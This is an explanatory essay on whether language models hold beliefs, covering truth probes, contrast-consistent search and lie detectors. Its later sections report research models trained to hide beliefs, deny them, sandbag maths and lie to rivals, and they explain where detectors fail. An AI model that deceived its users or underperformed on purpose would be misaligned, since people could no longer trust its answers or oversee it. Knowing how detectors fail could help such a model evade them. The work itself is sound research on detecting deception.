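# Standards for Attributing Belief to Language Models

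## Belief, and why a text predictor might have it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates what comes next. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around these programs, and users readily say that the chatbots "know" or "think" things. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether such statements are ever literally true. They disagree about the models, but also about what a system needs in order to believe something and what evidence could show that a language model does.

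### From text to activations to probabilities

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain how one processes the phrase "The cat sat on the". The model splits the phrase into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. At this stage the numbers for "sat" reflect that word alone. The lists then pass through a series of layers, dozens in a large model. Each layer computes a new list for every token by mixing in information from earlier tokens, so after a few layers the numbers for "sat" may also encode that "cat" is the subject. The list a layer computes for a token is called the token's activation at that layer.

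After the final layer, the model uses the last token's activation to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, $P(\text{next token} \mid \text{all tokens so far})$. "Mat" gets a fairly high probability and "aardvark" a very low one. A simple program around the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The skill comes from training, and no one writes facts about the world into the model by hand. An algorithm feeds the model enormous amounts of human text and gradually adjusts its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and human rankings of its answers, so that it responds to requests instead of merely continuing text.

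Nobody labels the activations, so researchers find out what they encode by using a probe, a small separate classifier that takes only a model's activations as input and predicts some property of the text, here whether a sentence is true. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes the usual method. Researchers collect sentences that are plainly true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They run each one through the model and save the activation of its last token at a late layer. They use the last token because information in these models only flows forwards, so only that token's activation can depend on the whole sentence. In "The earth is round", for example, the activation for "The" cannot depend on the word "round". They then train the probe to turn each saved activation $a$ into a number near 1 for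 true sentences and near 0 for false ones. The simplest probes compute $\sigma(w \cdot a + b)$, where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1.

That number may not be the model's degree of belief, even though it looks like one, because the researchers trained the probe, not the model, to predict whether statements are true.

### What it is to believe something

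To believe that it will rain is to take it to be true that it will rain. In this sense, a person either believes something or doesn't. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A person's credences ought to be consistent with each other, so someone with credence 0.9 in rain should have credence 0.1 in no rain.

Philosophers agree less about what it takes for a creature or machine to be in such a state. Representationalism, which Goldstein and Levinstein associate with Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, holds that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. Interpretationism, the view of Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain and predict its behaviour, whatever is inside it. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, because behaviour reveals what someone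 believes only given what they want. For example, a man who leaves his umbrella at home may expect sunshine, or he may enjoy getting wet.

Suppose a chatbot outputs "Paris is in France". Representationalists and interpretationists would both want more evidence than the sentence, which a tape recorder could also produce. A representationalist would check whether some pattern in the model's activations carries the information that Paris is in France, and whether the model uses that pattern to answer other questions, such as which language to learn before moving to Paris. Researchers can test this with an intervention, which means editing a model's activations during a run to see whether its output changes as predicted. If they edit the pattern to encode Italy, the chatbot should start recommending Italian. An interpretationist could look only at behaviour across many tasks, checking whether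 the chatbot sends a traveller to the right country, whether it corrects a user who puts Paris in Italy, and whether "it wants to help and takes Paris to be in France" predicts what it does next better than a simpler description would. Goldstein and Levinstein think the representationalist has the easier job here. Researchers can inspect every activation in a model, but they have far less behaviour to go on than they have with people.

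Neither theory, as stated, mentions consciousness. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel thinks that full human belief involves dispositions to conscious experience, and he coins "belief*" for what remains without them. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it reliably says so when asked, relies on it when other answers depend on it, rarely contradicts it, and holds steady until new evidence arrives. One can therefore ask whether a model has beliefs in this behavioural sense without deciding whether it experiences anything.

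### "All it does is predict the next word"

The best-known argument against attributing belief to language models starts from how they work. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model produces text without any intention to communicate and without any picture of the world or of what the reader is thinking, because it never shares thoughts with anyone during training. The paper calls the model a "stochastic parrot" because it stitches together forms of words according to how they combined in its training text, without reference to meaning.

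*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) sets out the argument in more detail. A model given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" continues with "Neil Armstrong". Given "Twinkle twinkle", it continues with "little star", and given a line about Frodo Baggins going home, it continues with "the Shire". A human reader sees a fact about the world, part of a nursery rhyme and a fact about a novel. The model finds the words most likely to follow in human text each time, and that operation does not distinguish between the three. Knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is therefore different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Someone can also know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle twinkle", even though there is no corresponding fact to know.

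Shanahan denies that what he calls the bare-bones model, the component that maps text to probabilities, has beliefs. He argues that its internal mechanisms, whatever they turn out to be, "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of what it predicts. He compares it to an encyclopedia, which contains knowledge without believing anything. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether a whole chatbot has beliefs, but for a simple one he answers no, because it cannot check its words against the world.

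Shanahan later softened his tone. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he denies that he ever meant models are "just" predictors in some deep metaphysical sense. His concern is when the word "belief" is apt, and the word originally described creatures that find things out and act differently as a result. A text-only chatbot cannot go and check whether a pot is full of water. As developers add vision, web search, the ability to run code and finally a body, he finds the word steadily less misleading. Many systems in use in 2026 have the first three, so by his standard the word is much less misleading for them than for the simple chatbot he first had in mind.

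Levinstein and Herrmann attack the claim about the bare-bones model. They grant that its output is a probability distribution over tokens, but deny that the mechanisms producing it must therefore be insensitive to truth. That inference fails because a system's goal does not determine the means it uses to achieve it.

Their example is an investor who cares only about profit. Nobody would conclude that she has no beliefs about firms, because she needs those beliefs to make the profit. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, makes the point exact. An agent of the standard kind picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility,

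$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s),$$

where $P(s)$ is her credence that the world is in state $s$ and $U(a,s)$ is how much she values the result of doing $a$ in that state. Say that a share gains her 100 if the firm does well and loses her 50 if it does badly, while a savings account pays a sure 20. With credence 0.7 in the firm, the share is worth 55 to her and she buys it. With credence 0.4 it is worth 10 and she opens the account. Profit is all she values in both cases, and what she does still turns on what she believes.

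Prediction could work the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some internal grasp of physics would help a model predict the next word of a physics textbook, and training favours whatever helps. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the opposite inference, which treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete account of what the system does. They add that developers now train models on more than next-token prediction. Shanahan's answer to that last point is that training on human ratings only changes the question from which words are likely to which words are likely *and* would please the raters. But if the raters prefer accurate answers, this description is as compatible with tracking truth as the old one, and arguably more so.

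Explaining a model's output by token prediction may not rule out explaining it by belief. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) observe that an account of someone's neurons does not normally show that she acted without beliefs, and they ask why an account of a model's token predictions should show that the model lacks them. They also find the token-level explanation uninformative because it fits any output after the fact, whereas "the model believes Paris is in France" leads us to expect some answers and not others.

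The reply refutes the inference from "predicts tokens" to "cannot track truth", I think completely, but it does not show that any model has a belief. The investor already had beliefs, so the example shows only that a narrow goal does not take them away. Some goals also don't require beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann cite work in evolutionary theory on conditions in which an organism gains nothing by learning about its surroundings before it acts, and on others in which accurate perception brings no advantage. A text predictor likewise benefits from tracking truth only some of the time, because it has to continue falsehoods, fiction and rhymes as well as facts. Tracking truth helps where writers tend to get things right, but elsewhere it may help more to track what people commonly say. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter", and only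 "largely" because someone also has to work out what would make an internal variable the sort of thing that can be true or false.

### The octopus

Shanahan's other complaint is that a model has no access to the world its words are about. Bender and Koller (2020) make the same point with a story in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict one islander's replies so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate him. It manages small talk, and when the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which followed similar messages before. Then a bear attacks her and she begs for help making a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it never learned what "stick"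 or "bear" refers to. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". If they are right, nothing inside such a system is about bears, so it can't have beliefs about them.

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, the request for help with a bear attack from their octopus thought experiment, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots handle such requests easily. The thought experiment is therefore wrong if read as a prediction that such systems cannot answer, though a defender can still say that the fluent advice means nothing to the system that produces it.

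Goldstein and Levinstein give several answers to this objection. Cats affect a model's activations through people who see cats and write about them, so a causal chain exists, even if it is long. Representation also does not need a direct causal link. A barometer reading represents a coming storm, though neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both. They also suggest that a capable enough reader of text could form hypotheses about what produced the text, much as scientists infer things too small to see. Finally, they call the objection fragile because many current models process both images and words with the same architecture, so an objection that works only against text-only models would have limited scope.

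The argument depends most on the suggestion about hypotheses, which is also the one they make most tentatively. They have no strong judgement about the octopus, which carries information about the catapult but may or may not have an internal representation of it that shapes its predictions. They admit that there is limited direct evidence of language models forming explicit hypotheses about the world. Their best support is a 2024 experiment by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on symbols emitted by a process with hidden states. The geometry of the activations came to mirror the credences that an ideal observer would have about those states. So a transformer can recover information about hidden states from the symbols alone. But the process was artificial, and it remains a conjecture that language models do something similar with text about cats and catapults.

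Millière and Buckner report a different account, from Mollo and Millière, in which cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. It depends instead on whether training selected internal states for getting facts about the world right, and training on human preferences for accurate answers may select such states.

### Why it matters: lies

Someone who states the wrong date for a battle is mistaken if they misremember it, but lying if they know the right date and intend to mislead. The wording can be identical in both cases, and the difference lies in what the speaker believes. Deception in general also depends on belief, since deceiving people means leading them towards something the deceiver does not believe.

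Levinstein and Herrmann remark that when language models confidently produce falsehoods, people sometimes call it hallucinating and sometimes lying. Which word fits depends on whether the model has a belief that its output contradicts. Asking the model will not settle this, because a model that outputs falsehoods about other subjects can also output them about its own beliefs. Researchers therefore hoped to read the belief from the model's activations, using a probe as a lie detector.

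## What truth probes find and where they fail

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to sort true sentences from false ones, and reported good results even on subjects left out of the training sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment the same year on Meta's LLaMA 30b and found that the probes did poorly when the test sentences were negated. That model is long out of date, but newer probes still show the same weakness.

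### Labelled probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 sentences on six subjects: animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. About half were true. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so a probe that had only learned something about city names, for example, would fail. Levinstein and Herrmann kept this design and added 10,000 sentences about capitals. They read activations from three late layers and kept the best of ten probes each time. Accuracy on the held-out subject ranged from 69% for elements to 97% for capitals, where overlap with the sentences about cities helped. On scientific facts, the probe for the last layer was 82.6% accurate.

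When researchers negated some of the sentences used to test truth probes, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy at the last layer fell to 40.8%. They tested sentences about facts and about companies at three layers each, and five of the six results were worse than guessing.

A probe that ignored "not" would give a sentence and its negation the same score, so it would get the negation wrong whenever it got the original right. Its accuracy on the negated facts would be about 17%. The real probes did better than that, so they were not simply ignoring the word, but whatever they had found did not reverse when negation changed whether a sentence was true.

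More training data helped only a little. In a second round, the probes were trained on all the plain sentences, including the originals of the negated test sentences, and on 550 labelled negations about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to 52.6% at the last layer and 60.1% at the best one. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not elsewhere. LLaMA 30b may still have tracked truth in some way that the probes missed, and Levinstein and Herrmann expected that training on more negations would produce better probes.

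### Looking for coherence instead

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) does without labels. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), on the idea that truth has a structure which few other features in a model share: if a sentence is true, its negation is false. The probe sees the activations for a sentence $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, gives them scores $p^+$ and $p^-$ between 0 and 1, and learns to make this loss small:

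$$L = \underbrace{(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores sum to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the confidence loss penalises this.

Suppose the probe gives a sentence 0.6 and its negation 0.4. The scores sum to 1, so the consistency loss is zero, and the confidence loss is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. If the scores are 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the total loss is only $0.01^2 = 0.0001$. Training therefore pushes the scores towards 0 and 1 even if the model's own credence is 0.6. At best, CCS can find which of the two sentences the model takes to be true, but not how sure the model is.

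A probe can also reach a low loss without detecting truth. If it detects only the word "not", it can give every plain sentence 0.99 and every negated one 0.01. Its loss is then 0.0001, but its accuracy is 50%, since half the plain sentences are false. Burns and colleagues knew of this danger and tried to remove the difference between plain and negated sentences by rescaling each group's activations, subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. They reported accuracy often above 80%, but only 62.1% on GPT-J, the one model in their study with the same basic design as LLaMA.

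On LLaMA 30b, Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes reached very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, but only 50% to 57% accuracy. A CCS probe cannot score below 50%, because its training does not fix which end of the scale means "true", so researchers pick the end that scores better. At one layer, the average score was 0.990 for plain sentences and 0.012 for negated ones, so the probe was detecting negation despite the rescaling. The journal version of the paper limits this claim to probes that were small neural networks. The simplest linear probes could not separate the two groups after rescaling, but Levinstein and Herrmann report that these also found low-loss directions unrelated to truth.

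Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the problem is general. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, if $h$ is 1 when the question has the feature and 0 when it doesn't, a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has a consistency loss of $(1 - h - (1 - h))^2 = 0$. Its confidence loss is also zero because one of the scores is always 0. The theorem shows only that such probes exist, and training might never find them, so they also ran experiments. They asked a model whether film reviews were positive and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and in many runs the CCS probe sorted the prompts perfectly by their last word.

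### Why better data may not be enough

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better sentences alone can repair these methods. To train a labelled probe, researchers need sentences whose truth nobody disputes, so they have to leave out "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". But nearly all the remaining sentences are ones that people commonly believe, can look up and find in textbooks. On such data, a probe for "true" and a probe for "true and commonly believed" give the same answers, so researchers cannot tell from a high score which one they have built. The two probes give different answers on disputed claims, where a truth probe would be most useful and where researchers have no labels to check it.

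In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a small game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, that it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. The true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are therefore always the same in conversations with allies and always opposite in conversations with rivals. A probe trained only on conversations with allies could be tracking either.

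Jayabahu tried this on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through reward training to give rivals the false bit every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still contained the information, and the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Since the prompt states the bit, the second probe may only be reading a stored copy of the input, and Jayabahu claims nothing about belief.

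Training on mixed data can therefore help a probe tell two labels apart, once someone has realized they could be confused. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found the same on a larger scale in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, worked well on others, such as logic or facts about novels. They performed close to chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. So when a probe fails to transfer, as the 2023 probes did on negations, the model may still have a general truth direction that the training data did not pick out.

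Coherence cannot fill the gap that labels leave. For any sentence $x$ and any property $P$ that it might have,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1,$$

because the second claim is just the negation of the first. If the probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed is 0.7, the probability that it is false or not commonly believed has to be 0.3. Scores for "true and commonly believed" can thus be as coherent as scores for "true". Levinstein and Herrmann add that testing all the axioms of probability would rule out some properties, but nowhere near all.

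Truth has more natural rivals than this formula, which arguably needs an odd probe that looks for "true and commonly believed" in plain sentences and "false or not commonly believed" in negated ones. Someone who has an opinion on every question agrees with exactly one sentence in each pair, so "Alice thinks so" is as coherent as truth. Farquhar and colleagues also tested this by adding "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to the prompts about film reviews, and CCS recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

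Even a probe that tracked the truth perfectly might not measure the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who predicts share prices by relying entirely on an uncle who is always wrong. When the uncle predicts a rise, the forecaster predicts a fall. The forecasts are excellent and depend only on the uncle's opinions, but they are the opposite of what the uncle believes, and he keeps buying the shares he expects to rise. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate probabilities from information that the model may use differently or not at all. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore borrow Jacqueline Harding's requirement that the system itself must use the pattern.

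The general truth direction in Llama 3.3 70B may play no part in producing the model's answers, even though it is the direction best suited to a lie detector. When Ying and colleagues edited activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Editing along the general direction made the model slightly worse on this measure.

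A probe can also be more accurate than a model's answers without revealing anything that the model "knows" and withholds. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with the answers of two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. The probes were more accurate, but largely because their confidence better matched how often they were right. Confident probes rarely contradicted confident answers on two of the sets, but often did on the third, where the probes also made many errors. Liu and colleagues point out that the probes' better scores are unsurprising, since the probes had trained on many labelled examples and the models answered without such training.

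### Lies with a verified belief behind them

To test a lie detector, researchers first need to know what the model believes. A model trained to output "the sky is green" may still believe the sky is blue, may have changed its belief, or may have learned a reflex with no belief behind it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them had the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. That makes earlier results hard to interpret, whether the detectors did well or badly.

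They tested four detectors:

- A chain-of-thought judge, which is another language model (GPT-5.5 Pro) that reads the tested model's written reasoning along with its answer.
- The Apollo probe, which reads activations from the answer and has trained on text produced under instructions to be honest or to deceive.
- The Did-You-Lie probe, which reads activations at the point where the model replies yes or no to "did you lie?"
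- A classifier with no access to activations, which uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated questions asked after the answer.

The first test used prompts to make 31 open-weight models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, answer trivia questions falsely. It included only questions that a model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors did better on more capable models, so at least they don't work only on small, old ones.

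For the harder test, they trained 13 models, all based on Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B, to have a hidden belief or aim and deny it. One set of models learned to assume the user was a woman. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, one of these models wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form, although the request gave no hint of the user's gender. When a user asked directly what gender it thought they were, it replied that it had no information about that.

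Cooney and colleagues checked in two ways that the models held the beliefs. They discarded every run in which the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But the models had trained on written reasoning like this, so they might have learned only to produce the words. The researchers therefore also tested them on new kinds of tasks in which the belief mattered but no one asked about it. The Qwen 3.5 models trained to assume the user's gender acted on that assumption in 60% of these tasks, and the Qwen 3.6 models did so in 78%. Models trained to deliberately do badly at maths in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths problems.

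On these models the judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so 0.5 is guessing. The other detectors fell a long way from their scores for prompted lies on the same base models:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
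|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge had an advantage because it read the same written reasoning that the researchers had used to decide which runs to keep. Every lie in the test was therefore one that a reader of the reasoning could already have spotted, so the judge's score of 0.82 is little evidence of how well it would do on a model that keeps its belief out of its written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge the circularity. Proving that a model believes the opposite of its answer is itself a form of lie detection, so any test of this kind favours lies that some method can already detect.

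Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning they still tended to score lies above honest answers, so their low scores don't show that the beliefs left no trace in the activations. Part of the failure came from the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary conversations and which was no longer suitable. The probes also failed for different reasons. When a prompt alone made the base model hide what it took the user's gender to be, the Apollo probe still scored only 0.5, so it fails on this style of lie whether training or a prompt produces it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the same test, which suggests that training caused its low score on the trained model. The French translations and the maths problems, which could be found without a detector, come closest to evidence of belief in the study.

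### Role-play

A model playing a flat-earther writes falsehoods that fit the character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether probes flag these falsehoods. It sets aside whether the belief belongs to the character or the model, and compares each answer with the model's "default belief", meaning what the model consistently answers as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The dataset contains 8,916 answers from three models, half given as the ordinary assistant and half while playing one of 15 characters, including a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter world.

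Of eight earlier probes tested on Llama 3.3 70B, most had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 for separating true answers from false ones. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, and every true answer followed the assistant's usual prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the prompt. When both answers followed the character's prompt, the Did-You-Lie probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so it usually ranked the false answer as the more honest one. A probe trained on pairs of true and false answers to identical prompts fell only from 0.906 to 0.901.

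To find out what the failing probes were tracking, von Klinski and colleagues built tests in which truth conflicted with some other feature. In one, the model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. Its reply is either "(13)", which is right but breaks the rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On Llama, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 and most were under 0.2, so they generally rated the wrong answer as more truthful because it followed instructions. The exception was a probe that rated false answers as more truthful than true ones on several of the other tests. In most training sets for lie detectors, the honest answer also follows instructions, and the probes had learned to detect instruction-following instead of honesty.

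The training data for their own probe break this link by including prompts such as "always answer with No", followed by a question whose correct answer is yes, and labeling answers only by correctness. The probe scored 0.980 on the original role-play answers and 0.976 when both answers followed the character's prompt. It also passed all three of their tests for misleading features, but they had designed its training with those features in mind, and there are probably other misleading features that nobody has identified. The Did-You-Lie probe on Gemma 4 31B passed the same three tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on role-play when both answers followed the character's prompt.

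The new probe's strong result shows that while Llama plays a flat-earther, its activations still distinguish what the assistant would normally answer from what the character answers. It is less clear that the probe is reading a belief. In a related study of role-play, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black warn that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead. Von Klinski and colleagues also dropped every question that the assistant got wrong, so in the remaining data "what the model believes by default", "what is true" and "what most educated people think" pick out the same answers. To separate the model's belief from the truth, researchers would need questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong, and a probe whose output matches the wrong answers.

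## Four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief

A probe can score well without detecting a belief, so researchers need a standard for deciding when it has detected one. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) propose four conditions on an internal state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. If a state meets these conditions well enough, they call it a belief-like representation.

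### Why look inside the model

Economists and decision theorists can measure a person's credences from the outside. One way is to offer someone a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if a certain team wins. If she picks the first, she thinks rain is more likely. Another is to pay her for a forecast according to the Brier score. If she announces a credence of $x$ in rain, she receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if it rains and $1-x^2$ dollars if it doesn't. When her real credence is $p$, she expects to receive

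$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2] + (1-p)(1-x^2),$$

and this is highest when $x = p$. With a real credence of 0.7, she expects 79 cents for announcing 0.7, 75 cents for announcing 0.5 and 70 cents for announcing 1, so honesty pays best.

Both methods need someone who wants the money. A language model can't receive money, and it's unclear whether it would care about money if it could. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models did too little for anyone to infer stable beliefs from their behaviour alone. This second reason has since weakened, because *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that attributing beliefs to highly capable models helps to predict what they do.

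However, researchers can look inside a model, and they can ask it each question with no memory of the last one. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false, or with a level of confidence, and whose tags help determine the model's output. They don't think that belief in general requires finding such a mechanism, since people successfully attributed beliefs to each other long before anyone could scan a brain.

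The four conditions are meant to pick out states that play the role of a belief inside the model and are useful to people trying to interpret it. A state that played this role but that nobody could measure would not qualify. All four conditions come in degrees, and the better a state meets them, the more it helps to think of it as a belief.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions. They trained linear probes on each layer's activations and on the output of single attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The probes on attention heads gave the most encouraging results.

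### Accuracy

Accuracy requires a probe's readings of the state to be mostly correct on questions where the model should have true beliefs. If the state encodes credences, they should do well on a measure such as the Brier score. The condition is included because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. If a model's supposed beliefs were mostly false and this did not affect its performance, calling them beliefs would not explain anything.

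There is some evidence that tracking truth helps a text predictor. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Later it learned to separate true statements from false ones, and its predictions improved because it could use the truth or falsity of one statement to help predict the next. They found a similar pattern in ordinary pretrained models.

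To measure accuracy, researchers need questions that have known answers and that the model is likely to get right. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it's raining or whether there are chairs in the room, but not about monetary policy. The choice of questions matters for probes too. In small language models, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that a single direction fell further behind a full linear probe when the model could produce fewer of the facts. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest including claims that no model could reasonably be sure of, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way", to check that the state doesn't encode confidence about them.

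Mendozza and Søgaard found that large models are strongly sensitive to truth. But accuracy alone can't identify a belief, because the sentences that researchers can label as true are also commonly believed.

The condition also seems to exclude a believer who has been systematically misled. A model trained entirely on a fabricated encyclopedia might draw sensible conclusions from it and still be wrong about nearly everything. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones might be more appealing philosophically, but they reject this option because reasonableness is much harder to test. It's difficult to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on most of the good text on the internet. They add that only true beliefs explain success. They allow that reasonableness might be the better condition for models trained on specially prepared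 data.

The point about testing is convincing, but the point about success is less so. A sailor with a wrong chart steers by false beliefs, and those beliefs explain why the ship runs aground. Accuracy therefore works better as a check that researchers have found the right state than as a requirement for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein partly treat it this way, since they describe true beliefs as a starting point and hope to use the same methods to find false ones later. The accuracy condition also allows isolated errors. A model trained to assume that every user is a woman could meet it, as long as the same state was accurate about cities and chemical elements.

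### Coherence

For coherence, the state's truth assignments should be consistent and should extend to logical combinations of sentences. A probe that works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and". If the state encodes credences, they should obey the rules of probability. Sentences with the same meaning, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", should get the same score.

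Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for this. Standard theories of rational belief require it. A measurement that changes with the wording is unreliable. And if a model's scores for "seven is larger than two" and "two is smaller than seven" were far apart, there would be no good answer to what it believes about the two numbers.

A simple check uses the word "and". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe gives sentence A a score of 0.9 and sentence B a score of 0.8. "A and B" can't be more probable than B, so its score should be at most 0.8. The chance that A is false is 0.1 and the chance that B is false is 0.2, so the chance that at least one of them is false is at most 0.3, and "A and B" should score at least 0.7. In general,

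$$P(A)+P(B)-1 \;\le\; P(A \wedge B) \;\le\; \min\{P(A),P(B)\}.$$

A probe fails the coherence condition if it returns 0.85 for "A and B" but a lower probability for A or B alone. This check doesn't require knowing whether A or B is true, so it also works on disputed claims.

Most experiments with combined sentences apply a weaker test. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on single statements in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". Every probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.5, which they counted as success, although "or" was harder on three of the six topics. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks sentences, so the probe that returned 0.85 could have a perfect AUROC if it scored every false sentence lower.

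In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether probes respond properly to evidence. They gave models with 7 and 13 billion parameters a premise about a picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by the conclusion "The children are wet". The premise should raise the probe's score for the conclusion, while an unrelated premise or a string of random characters should not change it. Relevant premises generally did change the scores, but irrelevant ones often did too. This is a failure of coherence, as it would be in a person whose confidence that the children were wet changed after reading gibberish.

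Mendozza and Søgaard rated coherence as moderate across the models they tested, weaker than accuracy. Even perfect coherence would not be enough for a state to count as a belief, since the scores for "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as the scores for "this is true".

### Uniformity

Uniformity requires the state to encode truth in the same way across subjects, so that one decoding method works for all of them. It differs from coherence, which concerns logical combinations. If a model stored truth along one direction for claims about cities but reversed that direction for claims about plants, that would count against uniformity. The condition matters in practice because researchers who know that the encoding is uniform can train a probe on settled facts and use it to read the model's beliefs about unsettled questions.

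Herrmann and Levinstein reported some weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). In LLaMA-2-13B, sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" separated into true and false along one direction, and their negations separated along another roughly at right angles to it. The two directions were opposite in earlier layers and lined up in later ones. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the activations mix truth with something like close association. The close association between "Paris" and "France" correlates with truth in a plain sentence and with falsehood in a negated one.

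Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler made this more precise in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found two directions in several models. Along the general truth direction, $t_G$, true sentences lie on one side whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity-sensitive direction, $t_P$, true sentences lie on one side if they are plain and on the other if they are negated. In the simplest version, plain sentences separate along $t_G + t_P$ and negated ones along $t_G - t_P$. A probe trained only on plain sentences learns the sum, and whether it transfers to negated ones depends on

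$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

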